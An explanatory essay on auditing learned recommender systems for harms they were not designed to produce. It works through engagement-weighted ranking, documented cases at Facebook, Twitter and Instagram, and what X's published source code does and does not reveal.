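# Can opaque recommender systems be audited for harms they were not designed to produce?

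## What is a learned recommender, and what counts as a harm it was not designed to produce?

A recommender is a system that selects and orders items (posts, videos, products, advertisements) for each user of a service. Recommenders produce the feeds on Facebook, TikTok and X, the suggestions beside a YouTube video and the rows of films on Netflix. Amazon launched the first widely known online recommender in the late 1990s. Social networks adopted recommenders only in the 2010s, and at first their engineers wrote the rules by hand. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, describes one example, Facebook's EdgeRank, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). EdgeRank, in use around 2010, multiplied a score for how close the user was to the poster by a score for the type of post, and lowered the result as the post aged. Engineers decided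 how much a photo should count relative to plain text, and no part of the system was trained.

Large platforms have since handed most of that work to a ranking model, the learned part of a recommender, which predicts from past behaviour how a user will engage with each candidate item, meaning whether they will watch, like, reply to or share it. Companies also care about other things, such as advertising revenue and whether people come back next month, but Narayanan points out that none of those goals helps much when software must decide what to show one person at one moment. Companies use engagement as a proxy for those goals because they can measure it for every post in every feed.

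### From request to feed

When a person opens the For You tab on X, formerly Twitter, the system fetches their recent likes, replies and shares, along with the list of accounts they follow, according to the notes to X's published code (X, 2026). It then gathers recent posts from those accounts and searches the whole platform for others. For this search, one model turns the person's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers line up best with the person's (those with the largest dot product). Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who traced the path of a post through an earlier release of the code, put the total from both sources at about 1,700 posts. This first selection is quick and crude because no platform can run its full ranking model on every post while someone waits for a screen to load.

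Filters then remove duplicates, stale posts, posts the person has already seen, and anything from accounts they have blocked or muted. The remaining posts go to the ranking model. X's is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which outputs fifteen probabilities for each post. They include the chance that the person will like the post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it or follow its author, as well as the chance that they will block the author or report the post.

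A single number has to come out of those fifteen, and the usual way to get it is a weighted sum, with one term for each kind of engagement:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The probabilities come from the trained model and differ for every pairing of user and post. The company chooses the weights, which set how much a reply counts relative to a like. On X, blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. Facebook's 2018 formula had the same structure, plus an adjustment for how close the user was to the poster. It weighted a reshare thirty times as heavily as a like.

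After scoring, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, so that one account cannot fill the screen, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the person does not follow. It sorts the list, keeps the top posts, and runs a final filter for deleted posts, spam and gore. It then inserts advertisements and suggested accounts between the posts. X adds what the person does while scrolling to the record it uses for its next predictions, which creates a feedback loop.

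In an example with invented numbers, a like has weight 1, a reply has weight 10, and nothing else counts. For one user, the model predicts that a calm post has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, while an angry post has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a reply.

- Calm post: 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20
- Angry post: 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.54

The angry post scores much higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and no line of code mentions anger. The model can produce this ranking without a concept of anger, as long as it has learned that posts like this one draw replies from people like this user. With a reply weight of 1, the calm post would lead by 0.11 to 0.09, but the order flips once the weight passes 1.5. An engineer who raised it to 10 to encourage conversation would have promoted the angry post without considering whether to do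 so.

Negative weights could stop the angry post from outranking the calm one, but they would have to be large. If the user also has a 0.002 chance of reporting the angry post, a report would need a weight of −170 to bring the angry post's score down to 0.20. A worse problem, which no choice of weight fixes, is that reports and blocks only register dislike. Someone in a crisis who watches videos about self-harm to the end, and then looks for more, may never report or block anything and so send only positive signals.

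Something like the invented case does occur. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm picked for them. Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

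### Harm that nobody wrote in

An unintended harm is damage to users or society that is a by-product of what the system optimises and that no part of the system was designed to cause. The angry feed would qualify if it damaged anyone, but we can't tell whether it did from the arithmetic alone.

This is different from a software fault. If a bug lets posts from blocked accounts through, the system has departed from its specification, and a programmer can repair the faulty line. In the worked example, the system works as specified, and a more accurate ranking model would only put the angry post on top more reliably.

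A harm that a system was not designed to produce also differs from one chosen deliberately. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines built with IBM and launched in 1960. Staff at American noticed that travel agents tended to book whichever flight appeared first on the screen, so they chose sorting criteria that favoured the airline's own flights. The airline's president testified before Congress that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre" for creating the system. The damage to competitors was intended, and anyone who obtained the sorting rules could have seen that from them.

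A side effect that a company knows about and tolerates is harder to classify. In early 2021 Facebook surveyed users and trained models to classify posts as "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts with higher reach were more likely to be bad. The first model the company built to demote them suppressed objectionable content, but people then opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version. Nobody had designed the feed to spread such posts, but after that test the company chose how many to leave in it, knowing that stronger demotion had reduced app visits.

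Here an accident is hard to distinguish from a decision, because a company can learn that its ranking causes a harm and leave the ranking unchanged. The evidence of what the company knew is in internal experiments and memos, so an outsider watching feeds cannot tell whether it was unaware of the harm or tolerated it. Platforms that fail to act are not always tolerating a harm. Narayanan thinks money explains only part of their inaction, since many of the harms never show up in the short experiments companies use to judge changes to the algorithm.

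It seems most useful to define an unintended harm by its origin. A harm that began as a by-product is still unintended after the company learns of it, and an auditor has to look for it in the same places, though what the company knew does affect blame. European law takes a similar approach. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the society-wide dangers of their services, and its wording covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, which is a lower bar than intent (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023, *Auditing Recommender Systems*).

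### Why these systems are hard to see into

Narayanan objects to treating recommenders as black boxes too complicated to understand. The large platforms' training objectives and inputs are well known, and their engineers discuss them at conferences. This is true of the general design, but an auditor wants to know what a particular system does to particular people, which is hard to find out for three reasons.

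Secrecy is the obvious source of opacity. Companies withhold weights, models and data as trade secrets, and sometimes for a better reason. For example, Sandvig and colleagues note that Reddit published its ranking code but withheld the part that protects its voting from spambots. A company or a court can lift secrecy, whatever the motive for it.

Disclosure would then be limited by the learned weights, the numbers inside the trained model (as opposed to the handful of weights in the scoring formula), because people cannot interpret them. Narayanan explains why using matrix factorisation, a technique that became well known through a competition Netflix launched in 2006. It takes a huge, mostly empty grid of users' ratings of videos and finds hidden attributes that would reproduce the pattern. In a toy case, one attribute might correspond to "funny" and another to "informative", but the technique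 does not supply these labels or need them to predict well. Real systems have hundreds or thousands of attributes, many of which may match no word that anyone uses.

Even a perfectly legible model would not reveal behaviour that depends on users and content outside it. In 2012 some YouTube uploaders drew traffic by marking their videos as "responses" to popular clips on topical subjects and giving them thumbnails showing cleavage. YouTube had introduced the response feature to promote conversation between videos. Sandvig and colleagues argue that a recommender exploited in this way would mostly show people interested in politics videos advertised with breasts, and might depress political participation, though they acknowledge that nobody had studied whether it did. Nothing in the code concerned politics or breasts. The result also depended on what people uploaded and clicked, so they suggest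 that a harm may belong to the combination of an algorithm and its data rather than to either alone.

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the classic account of opacity, also divides it into three parts: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy (most people cannot read code), and the mismatch between mathematical optimisation over vast numbers of variables and the way humans reason. Secrecy appears in both divisions, and Burrell's mismatch covers the unreadable weights. The division here omits illiteracy, which is more a problem for the public than for auditors, who can hire someone who reads code, and adds the dependence on users and content as a separate source of opacity. Burrell did stress that data and code work together. But the main worked examples were a handwriting recogniser and a spam filter, which sort whatever arrives, whereas much of a recommender's input is people's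 reaction to its own earlier output.

### Exposure, amplification and effect

Complaints about recommenders often conflate claims about exposure, amplification, and effect, which need different evidence. Exposure is the content that appears in a user's feed. Amplification is how much more of that content appears than would appear in a stated baseline feed. Effect is what seeing the content does to the user.

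Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a nineteen-year-old follows several accounts that post about self-harm, and that 4 of the first 200 posts in the feed concern it. Those 4 posts are the person's exposure. If a newest-first feed from the same accounts would also have contained 4, the ranking has not amplified the exposure. If the ranked feed contains 12 instead, the ranking has tripled the exposure, but the posts may still have had no effect on the person, who may have scrolled past them all. Even without amplification, 4 posts might do serious damage to someone already in trouble.

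The word "tripled" depends on the baseline. If the baseline is instead a random sample of the platform's posts, of which perhaps one in 2,000 is about self-harm, the same 12 posts are a 120-fold amplification. Both figures are correct, but neither is very informative unless the report names the baseline. Date order is the usual baseline and a reasonable one, though Narayanan warns that it isn't neutral, because chronological feeds also favour accounts that already have an audience.

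Effect is by far the hardest of the three to establish. Meßmer and Degeling insist on separating the spread of content about depression or suicide from its impact on people. An auditor can observe the spread on the platform, but determining the impact, such as whether the content made anyone ill, requires psychological or sociological research beyond it.

### The kinds of audit

The word "audit" came to this field from studies of discrimination, in which researchers sent employers equivalent CVs under different names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and compared the replies. Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing internet platforms in a similar way and sketched five designs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) adapted the list for regulators and expanded it to six.

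| Kind of audit | What the auditor does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads source code and settings, or a plain-English description of them | The codebase, by disclosure or legal power |
| User survey | Asks people what they have met on the platform | Willing respondents; nothing from the platform |
| Scraping audit | Runs a program that collects content straight from the site | Pages that the program can load |
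| API audit | Sends queries through a data interface that the platform runs | The interface, usually on the platform's terms |
| Test accounts ("sock puppets") | Runs automated accounts that imitate users, and records their feeds | Accounts that the platform does not detect and close |
| Crowd-sourced audit | Has real people record what the platform shows them | Participants, often with a browser extension installed |

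The last row includes most data donation, in which users give researchers a record of what they saw and did. Every row below the first is possible with black-box access, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, although a regulator can use its powers to expand what an interface provides.

Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading code would reveal much and thought crowdsourcing the most promising design. The Ada Lovelace Institute saw more value in the code audit, which can at least establish what a learned system has been set to optimise, but conceded that outcomes are hard to see in code. Neither list has a separate entry for two methods that matter for unintended harms: examining the trained model itself, which requires white-box access to its weights and internal activations, and running experiments that change real users' feeds and measure what follows. An outcome-based audit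 measures what users see or what happens to them, without trying to explain the model's internals, and can draw on several of these methods at once.

Audits also differ in who conducts them. Meßmer and Degeling use a conventional division into first-party audits by a company's own staff, second-party audits by contractors the company hires, and third-party audits by outsiders with no contract with the company. Under this scheme, the independent audits that the DSA requires of very large platforms are second-party audits, because the platform chooses and pays the auditor.

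## How have unintended harms of recommenders come to light?

Between 2019 and 2025, the public learned of at least five cases in which a large platform's ranking had effects nobody intended. Outside researchers found one by buying advertisements. Company staff measured the other four, three of which became public only because journalists obtained internal documents.

### Job and housing advertisements

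An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, and Facebook decides which members of that audience see the ad. Each time a slot opens, Facebook holds an auction that considers both the advertiser's bid and a prediction of how likely the user is to click or buy. Because it uses that prediction, the auction works much like the ranking of a feed. The auction is meant to get advertisers more for their money.

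For years, complaints about discriminatory advertising on Facebook concerned the advertisers' choices. In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans, among others. The idea that Facebook's own choices could skew an ad's audience without anyone asking for it was still a conjecture in 2019. When the US housing department sued Facebook that year, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's ad delivery system played a part in discrimination.

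Some came to light when Ali, Korolova and colleagues ran experiments with Facebook ads, reported in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). They had the same access as any paying customer and spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads. In most experiments, they kept the audience, budget and timing the same and changed only the ads' content. Facebook tells advertisers the sex and location of the people they reach, but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina voter records, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from one set of media markets and Black voters from another, so they could infer a viewer's race from location. They repeated the housing experiments with the markets swapped, in case people in one city preferred cheaper homes.

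Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Advertisements for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver jobs was 75% Black. The Black share of the audience for housing advertisements ranged from 51% to 72%, depending on the advertisement.

Competition between advertisers explains some skew of this kind. When Ali and colleagues varied only the budget, the cheapest campaigns reached over 55% men and the most expensive under 45%, probably because women cost more to reach. But the job advertisements had equal budgets and ran at the same time, so they faced the same competition. To test whether viewers' clicks were responsible, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so viewers saw a blank white square. When these ads were targeted at the whole United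 States, the invisible masculine pictures still reached an audience of about 60% men and the invisible feminine ones about 45%, much like the visible versions. Viewers couldn't have been reacting to the pictures, so software must have been classifying them and predicting who would be interested.

Using the same predictions, the system showed an advertisement for country albums to an audience that was 80% white and one for hip-hop albums to an audience that was 13% white. Few people would call this a malfunction, but the same behaviour is treated differently under the law when the advertisement is for a job.

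In June 2022 Meta, as Facebook's parent company now calls itself, settled the housing case. It was the Justice Department's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty, and agreed to build a corrective system, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. This system compares each group's share of an advertisement's impressions (the times it appears on a screen) with that group's share of all the impressions its eligible audience receives:

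gap = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each have an eligible share of 0.5 but men receive 0.4 of the impressions and women 0.6, the gap is 0.1, meaning that a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men. The system then raises or lowers the bids Meta places for the advertiser to close the gap. Among housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions, the gap must be no more than 10% for 81% of advertisements by estimated race and for 91.7% by sex.

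A reviewer paid by Meta recalculates these figures from totals that Meta supplies, but runs no advertisements of its own. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran advertisements for *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, placing each one twice, once with the "housing" label that triggers the correction and once without. In all 18 comparisons by race, the gap exceeded 10% without the label and fell below 10% with it. Across all 36 pairs, however, the correction cut the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of the six comparisons for a hair-product advertisement, both demographic groups saw it less with the correction than without.

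Meta had voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit advertisements. When Imana and colleagues used the labels for those categories, the racial gap stayed above 10%, about the same as with no correction. This evidence is limited because the test used a single advertisement on three audiences, but it concerns employment, where the 2019 skews were largest. Court oversight of the settlement, which covers only housing, was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department.

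### Politicians on Twitter

Ali and colleagues had to reconstruct delivery from an advertiser's dashboard, but Twitter's staff already had a randomised experiment running. When the company introduced a ranked home timeline in 2016, it left a random 1% of accounts on the old newest-first version and used the comparison to improve the ranking. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) used the same group to study political amplification in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. They compared the group, which included nearly two million accounts active each day, with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline.

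They defined amplification by reach, counting a user as reached if at least half of a tweet stayed on the screen for half a second:

amplification = (share of the ranked group reached ÷ share of the newest-first group reached) − 1

Amplification of 0% means that ranking made no difference to the size of the audience, and 100% means that ranking doubled it. The researchers measured amplification for 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. In six countries, ranking amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. The difference was largest in Canada, where the Liberals gained 43% and the Conservatives 167%. In Britain, Labour gained 112% and the Conservatives 176%. The difference was statistically significant in every country except Germany. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones,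 contrary to what many critics of the platforms had expected.

Some individual politicians gained up to 400% in reach and others lost reach, but party made no detectable difference. This is compatible with the party-level pattern because a party's reach counts each user only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two parties have two politicians each. Under newest-first order, each politician reaches 100 people and no audiences overlap. Ranking then doubles each politician's reach to 200. If one party's two audiences stay separate, its reach rises from 200 to 400. If the other party's audiences come to overlap completely, its reach stays at 200, even though each of its politicians also gained 100%.

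Huszár and colleagues also examined about 100 million tweets that linked to American news articles. Using one set of media-bias ratings, they found that ranking favoured partisan outlets over centrist ones, and slightly favoured the partisan right over the partisan left. A second set of ratings gave somewhat different results, and they declined to endorse either set.

The experiment did not fully isolate the effect of ranked timelines. People in the newest-first group followed people with ranked timelines and saw what they shared, so the measured differences were probably smaller than the real ones. The newest-first group also still received personalised search results, trends and suggestions of whom to follow. Twitter had also kept changing the ranking over the years, partly in response to this experiment.

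The researchers suggested only that parties use Twitter in different ways and that the ranking may reward some of those ways more than others. When Twitter published the work, it said it knew what was happening, but that explaining why was "a significantly more difficult question to answer", since the pattern came from people and the platform interacting. The company said the amplification would be a problem if it came from how the algorithm was constructed rather than how people used it, and it had not yet established which. In remarks to a reporter that Gizmodo carried, Rumman Chowdhury, of the team responsible, said, "We can't model for how individuals or groups of people will use Twitter". Even employees of the company that owned the model, with data from a randomised experiment, could measure the skew to the percentage point but not explain it.

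Twitter offered aggregated data to researchers who wanted to reproduce the findings, and others have since reanalysed political amplification for different groups of users. X now ranks posts with a different model, so the 2020 figures come from a system it no longer uses.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour contact between friends and family. He cited research that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from internal documents that staff also had a commercial reason for the change, because comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017 and they feared that users would eventually leave.

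This change introduced the formula that counted a reshare with text or a substantial comment as thirty likes, and an emoji reaction or a reshare without text as five. Facebook got some of what it wanted. Time spent fell, but comments declined more slowly, and people found posts from close friends more meaningful.

By the summer of 2018, many users were telling Facebook's survey-takers that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed the company to complain that Facebook's new ranking formula rewarded divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed post about white people that had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from users arguing about race. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had a motive to complain, but Facebook's own data scientists largely agreed. They found misinformation, toxicity and violence "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April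 2019 company researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that 80% of its posts were negative, up from half, and blamed the new ranking.

Here the harm came through people who had learned what the formula rewarded, which makes it hard to foresee from the formula and hard to prove afterwards. The Polish figure is an estimate by party staff who had a strong motive to blame Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count begins between the Catalan clashes of autumn 2017 and the ranking change, so it is weak evidence about the ranking's effect.

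At least one Facebook employee foresaw part of the problem. From 2017, Facebook counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) quotes a staff member's warning that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait "inadvertently". A colleague answered, "It's possible." In 2019, data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. Facebook did not cut the angry reaction's weight to zero until September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

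Other remedies met resistance. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting posts likely to be reshared in long chains, but only for civic and health content and in a few countries. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test a wider change but not to launch it if it materially reduced the interaction metric. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

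The public learned most of this in September and October 2021, from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had disclosed. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and noted that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, the engineering vice-president in charge of ranking, said that people will exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to track down such problems.

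### The ranking fault of 2021–22

Facebook lowers the scores of posts from accounts that fact-checkers have repeatedly flagged for misinformation. In October 2021 its engineers noticed a surge of such posts in News Feed. The system was spreading the posts it was meant to suppress, and views of them rose by as much as 30%. The engineers could not find the cause at first. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then kept returning until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The fault had been in the software since 2019 but had no noticeable effect before the surge.

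The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) made the fault public at the end of that month. In the internal report the site had obtained, engineers estimated that as much as half of all News Feed views were at potential risk, and found that the system had also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. Meta's spokesman Joe Osborne confirmed the fault but described five occasions of "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". In an agency report carried by The Jakarta Post (2022), he called The Verge's account "vastly overstated". The two descriptions could both be right, since a 30% rise for a small set of accounts may barely change the total, but nobody outside Meta had the data to check.

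This was a software fault, not a by-product of what the system optimised, so someone reading the right code in 2019 could in principle have found it. But engineers with complete access noticed it only after views had risen, and then needed about five months to trace it.

### Teenagers on Instagram

Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then manually sampled what those teenagers had seen over three months. Reuters' *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* made the results public in October 2025. For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad, 10.5% of what they saw was close to eating-disorder content, compared with 3.3% for the others. This category covers posts that display or judge bodies as well as posts about disordered eating. The shares were 27% and 13.6%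 when other disturbing material, such as cruelty and risky behaviour, was included.

These are measurements of exposure. The study had no baseline feed, so it could not show amplification. The researchers also wrote that they could not establish the direction of causation, because unhappy teenagers might be seeking the material out. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who reviewed the work for Reuters, called the method robust and thought the findings supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. The findings are also consistent with a feed that follows what troubled teenagers already look for, and a ranking model trained on engagement could easily do both.

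Meta's existing screening tools, built to catch rule violations, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content. Most of this content was within the rules, so an audit that counted violations would have missed most of it.

Company researchers had been worried for some time. In a March 2020 slide presentation obtained by The Wall Street Journal (2021), they reported that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. Facebook later added notes to slides from its research on teenagers, saying that the method could not support causal claims. The newer study at least connects what teenagers said to what they had seen. Stone, replying for Meta, called it proof of the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences. He said Instagram had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed to teenagers since July 2025 and planned to bring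 what minors see into line with PG-13 films.

### Who found them, and what nobody found

| Case | When it began | When someone measured it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed job and housing advertisements | Unknown | 2019 | 2019 |
| Unequal amplification of politicians | 2016 at the earliest | From 2020 data | October 2021 |
| Divisive posts under Facebook's new weights | January 2018 | From summer 2018 | September 2021 |
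| Facebook's ranking fault | 2019, without visible effect until October 2021 | October 2021 | March 2022 |
| Body-focused content shown to unhappy teenagers | Unknown | 2023–24 | October 2025 |

In every case the evidence came from measuring outcomes, such as who saw an advertisement, how far a tweet travelled, or what filled a teenager's feed. The early warning about emoji reactions came closest to a discovery made by examining the design, but Facebook did not act on it until data scientists had evidence of outcomes. Merrill and Oremus describe another possible example, in which a Facebook data scientist discovered in 2019 that ranking scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but some posts scored as high as a billion, so halving a bad post's score could still leave it at the top of the feed. Anyone who knew the scoring rules could have worked this out without seeing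 any user's feed.

Outsiders were able to detect harms in Facebook's advertising, where the company sells access and reports to buyers on delivery. It offers no such reports for ordinary posts, which helps to explain why the findings about feeds came from company staff. Twitter chose to publish its staff's findings, unlike Meta. Regulators have since produced findings too, such as the European Commission's on TikTok.

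These cases do not show how common such harms are, because a harm is listed only if someone detects it and someone then makes it public. If platforms produce N harms and each has a probability p of being both detected and made public, the expected number of listed harms is N × p. Five would be expected from ten harms with a 50% chance of exposure or from 500 harms with a 1% chance, and the cases provide no separate estimate of p to distinguish between these possibilities.

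The value of p also probably differs between harms. Researchers found these skews where they could already sort people into groups, using Facebook's own reports of sex, voters' registered race, politicians' parties or teenagers' answers to a survey. If a feed harmed a few thousand people whom no record identifies, such as those in the first weeks of an eating disorder, the averages might not change.

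The selection also distorts the comparison between methods. When an engineer reads a proposal, sees the danger and stops the launch, no one is harmed and no journalist writes about it. A list of harms that happened therefore leaves out the cases in which examining the design worked.

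## What does reading the source code reveal?

Few researchers get to read a recommender's source code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 audits of online platforms. Only one of those audits inspected code directly, and it did not study a recommender. X is the only large social network to have published much of its recommender's code, so it is the main test case for auditing recommenders by reading their code.

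### X's releases, 2023 to 2026

Twitter, as X was then called, published much of its recommender's code on 31 March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, said outsiders could use it to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. The release included the formula for combining predictions of engagement, which no major platform had published before, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* One reply counted as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the original poster then engaged with it. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, reported these weights but called the release "highly redacted" because Twitter had left out the trained models and their data.

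In September 2025 X added about 65,000 lines of code in a single update. Much of the new code concerned Grok, a large language model that X had begun using to label posts. This time the scoring weights were missing.

X released a rewritten system in a new repository on 20 January 2026. Its engineers wrote that they had dropped "every single hand-engineered feature" (a signal chosen and coded by a person, such as an account's reputation score). A transformer adapted from Grok now uses each user's history of engagement to learn what matters. Musk promised monthly updates, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported, but the next major one took almost four months. The notes to the ranking model, xAI's *Phoenix* (2026), described the January files as "example code". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency,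 researchers say* (2026) that the release was "redacted" and gave only a pretence of transparency. X again withheld the weights, citing security.

According to Bessi (2026), the update of 15 May 2026 changed 187 files and turned the example into a program that anyone could run. X included a trained model of about 3 gigabytes, though it was a miniature version with two layers. Outsiders could use it to check that the code worked, but not to find out what X's own model had learned about its users.

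X published its fullest release on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the working scoring weights, the filters that hide posts, and the code that X uses to train and run its ranking model, Phoenix. X supplied synthetic data and scaled-down configurations for experiments. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide, says that X has still not published Phoenix's learned weights, the advertising auction, the instructions given to the language model that labels posts, or several severity thresholds, which X had replaced with the placeholder 9.99. The guide is a weak source because it is anonymous, but Antipov's inventory also contains no production model.

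| Release | What X published | Scoring weights | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the original system | Yes, in accompanying notes | No |
| September 2025 | The same system rebuilt, with Grok labels | No, all set to zero | No |
| January 2026 | A rewrite around one transformer | No | No |
| May 2026 | A version that outsiders can run | No | A miniature only |
| August 2026 | Production ranking, filtering and training code | Yes | Apparently not the production model |

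### Walking back from the timeline

Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 release. They did not examine any of the 2026 code, because they had started before the rewrite appeared and X's help pages still pointed to the older repository. Their findings therefore describe a system that X has since replaced, but nobody has published a comparable audit of the new one.

The release ran to roughly 615,000 lines, most of them in the programming languages Scala and Java, and covered dozens of separate services. Reading it all from top to bottom was impractical, so the researchers started with the code that assembles a user's timeline and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. They used X's public statements to identify which components to look for, and set aside any that the live timeline never called. They followed every remaining signal until it either resolved inside the repository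 or led out of it. Anthropic's Claude models helped them find definitions and trace references across files, and they then checked each claim against the code themselves.

They graded each component by how much of it a reader could reconstruct:

- **Fully inspectable:** the logic and its values are both there. For example, the code converts an account's standing in the network of follows into a reputation of 130 + 5.21 × ln(standing), rounded and kept between 0 and 100.
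- **Parameter-dependent:** the logic is there, but X sets the values elsewhere. The release contains a discount for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, with a default of 0.75 that X could override.
- **Interface only:** the code calls a service that X has not released. A reader can see that Grok labels posts as spam, but not how it decides.
- **Opaque:** only a name appears. An internal table lists "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds, and nothing in the release explains how a post gets onto it.

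In 13 places, the running code depended on something X had not released. These dead ends, as Bekavac and Mayer call them, include both ranking models, the definitions of Grok's labels, and an entire video product. The scoring weights are another dead end, because the release names 30 of them but gives each a default of 0.0. With those defaults, a weighted sum would give every post a score of zero, so X must have loaded the real values from somewhere else. Most of the permitted ranges ran from −10,000 to 10,000, so they did not show whether a given kind of engagement raised or lowered a post's score.

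Source code can also mislead auditors when it includes parts that the system no longer runs. X had left parts of its 2023 system in the repository, and Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references in them to settings that no longer existed. Among these were filters against posts from "competitor" accounts, but the 2025 timeline never ran that code. They say that if they had not checked which code was live, their audit would have reported mechanisms that X no longer used.

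### One reply, followed through the pipeline

To show how much a reader can work out from the source code, Bekavac and Mayer traced how it handles a reply that could be recommended to a viewer who does not follow the user who wrote it. That user has a blue checkmark, which X sells by subscription.

X first has to find the reply. The relevant code merges about 35 sources of posts from outside the viewer's network, but unpublished settings determine which sources run and how many posts each contributes. X then filters out stale, duplicate and already seen posts, and a reader can check these filters completely, including the 48-hour age limit. Next, X attaches information to the reply, including the author's paid status, a score for how well the reply matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels. All of this information comes from services outside the release.

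The ranking model, also outside the release, turns that information into fifteen probabilities, which X adds up using the missing weights. The released code then adjusts the total. With the default settings, it multiplies the total by 0.75 because the post is out of network and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, so the post keeps 56.25% of a score that readers can't calculate without the model and weights.

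Up to four filters may then remove the reply if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The remaining replies appear among about twenty other modules, such as advertisements and suggested accounts, at positions fixed in the code. An auditor can therefore describe the process in detail and name nearly every check in it, but cannot tell whether this reply would reach this viewer or whether the author's subscription helped.

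The Grok labels would be hard to audit even with fuller disclosure. X's older abuse classifier had published training code and eight named categories, so a researcher with access could have examined its classification boundaries. Grok is a language model and may label the same post differently on a second run. X stores one label per post, so an auditor would need those stored labels, as well as the model and its instructions, to reconstruct a past decision.

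### Complete code and the missing half of the sum

The August 2026 release published the weights, which had been the most conspicuous gap. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and sharing a post by copying its link 20. Muting the author has a weight of −58.8, and reporting the post −234. Each weight multiplies the *probability* that a given viewer will take that action, and the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. Some readers instead concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and the claim spread widely enough that X's developers added a correction the next day.

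These weights can go into the opening section's example of the calm and angry posts, with the same invented chances of a like and a reply.

- Calm post: 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10
- Angry post: 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.27

Adding reports can reverse the order, assuming that only the angry post draws any. If the model predicts a 0.002 chance of a report, the penalty is 234 × 0.002 = 0.468, and the angry post's score drops to about −0.20, well below the calm one's. If the predicted chance of a report is a thousandth of the chance of a like, which is nearer the average, the penalty is less than 0.01 and the angry post still scores well above the calm one. The order flips at a report probability of about 0.0007, or one in 1,400. Anyone can now calculate that threshold from the published code, but whether a real post falls above or below it depends on the learned weights and the behaviour they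 were learned from.

This limit would remain even if X published all of its code. Source code shows what the system is built to predict, how it combines the predictions, and how posts move from one stage to the next. But the associations between kinds of people and kinds of post are in the trained model, so X could change millions of feeds by retraining Phoenix on recent user behaviour, without changing the code.

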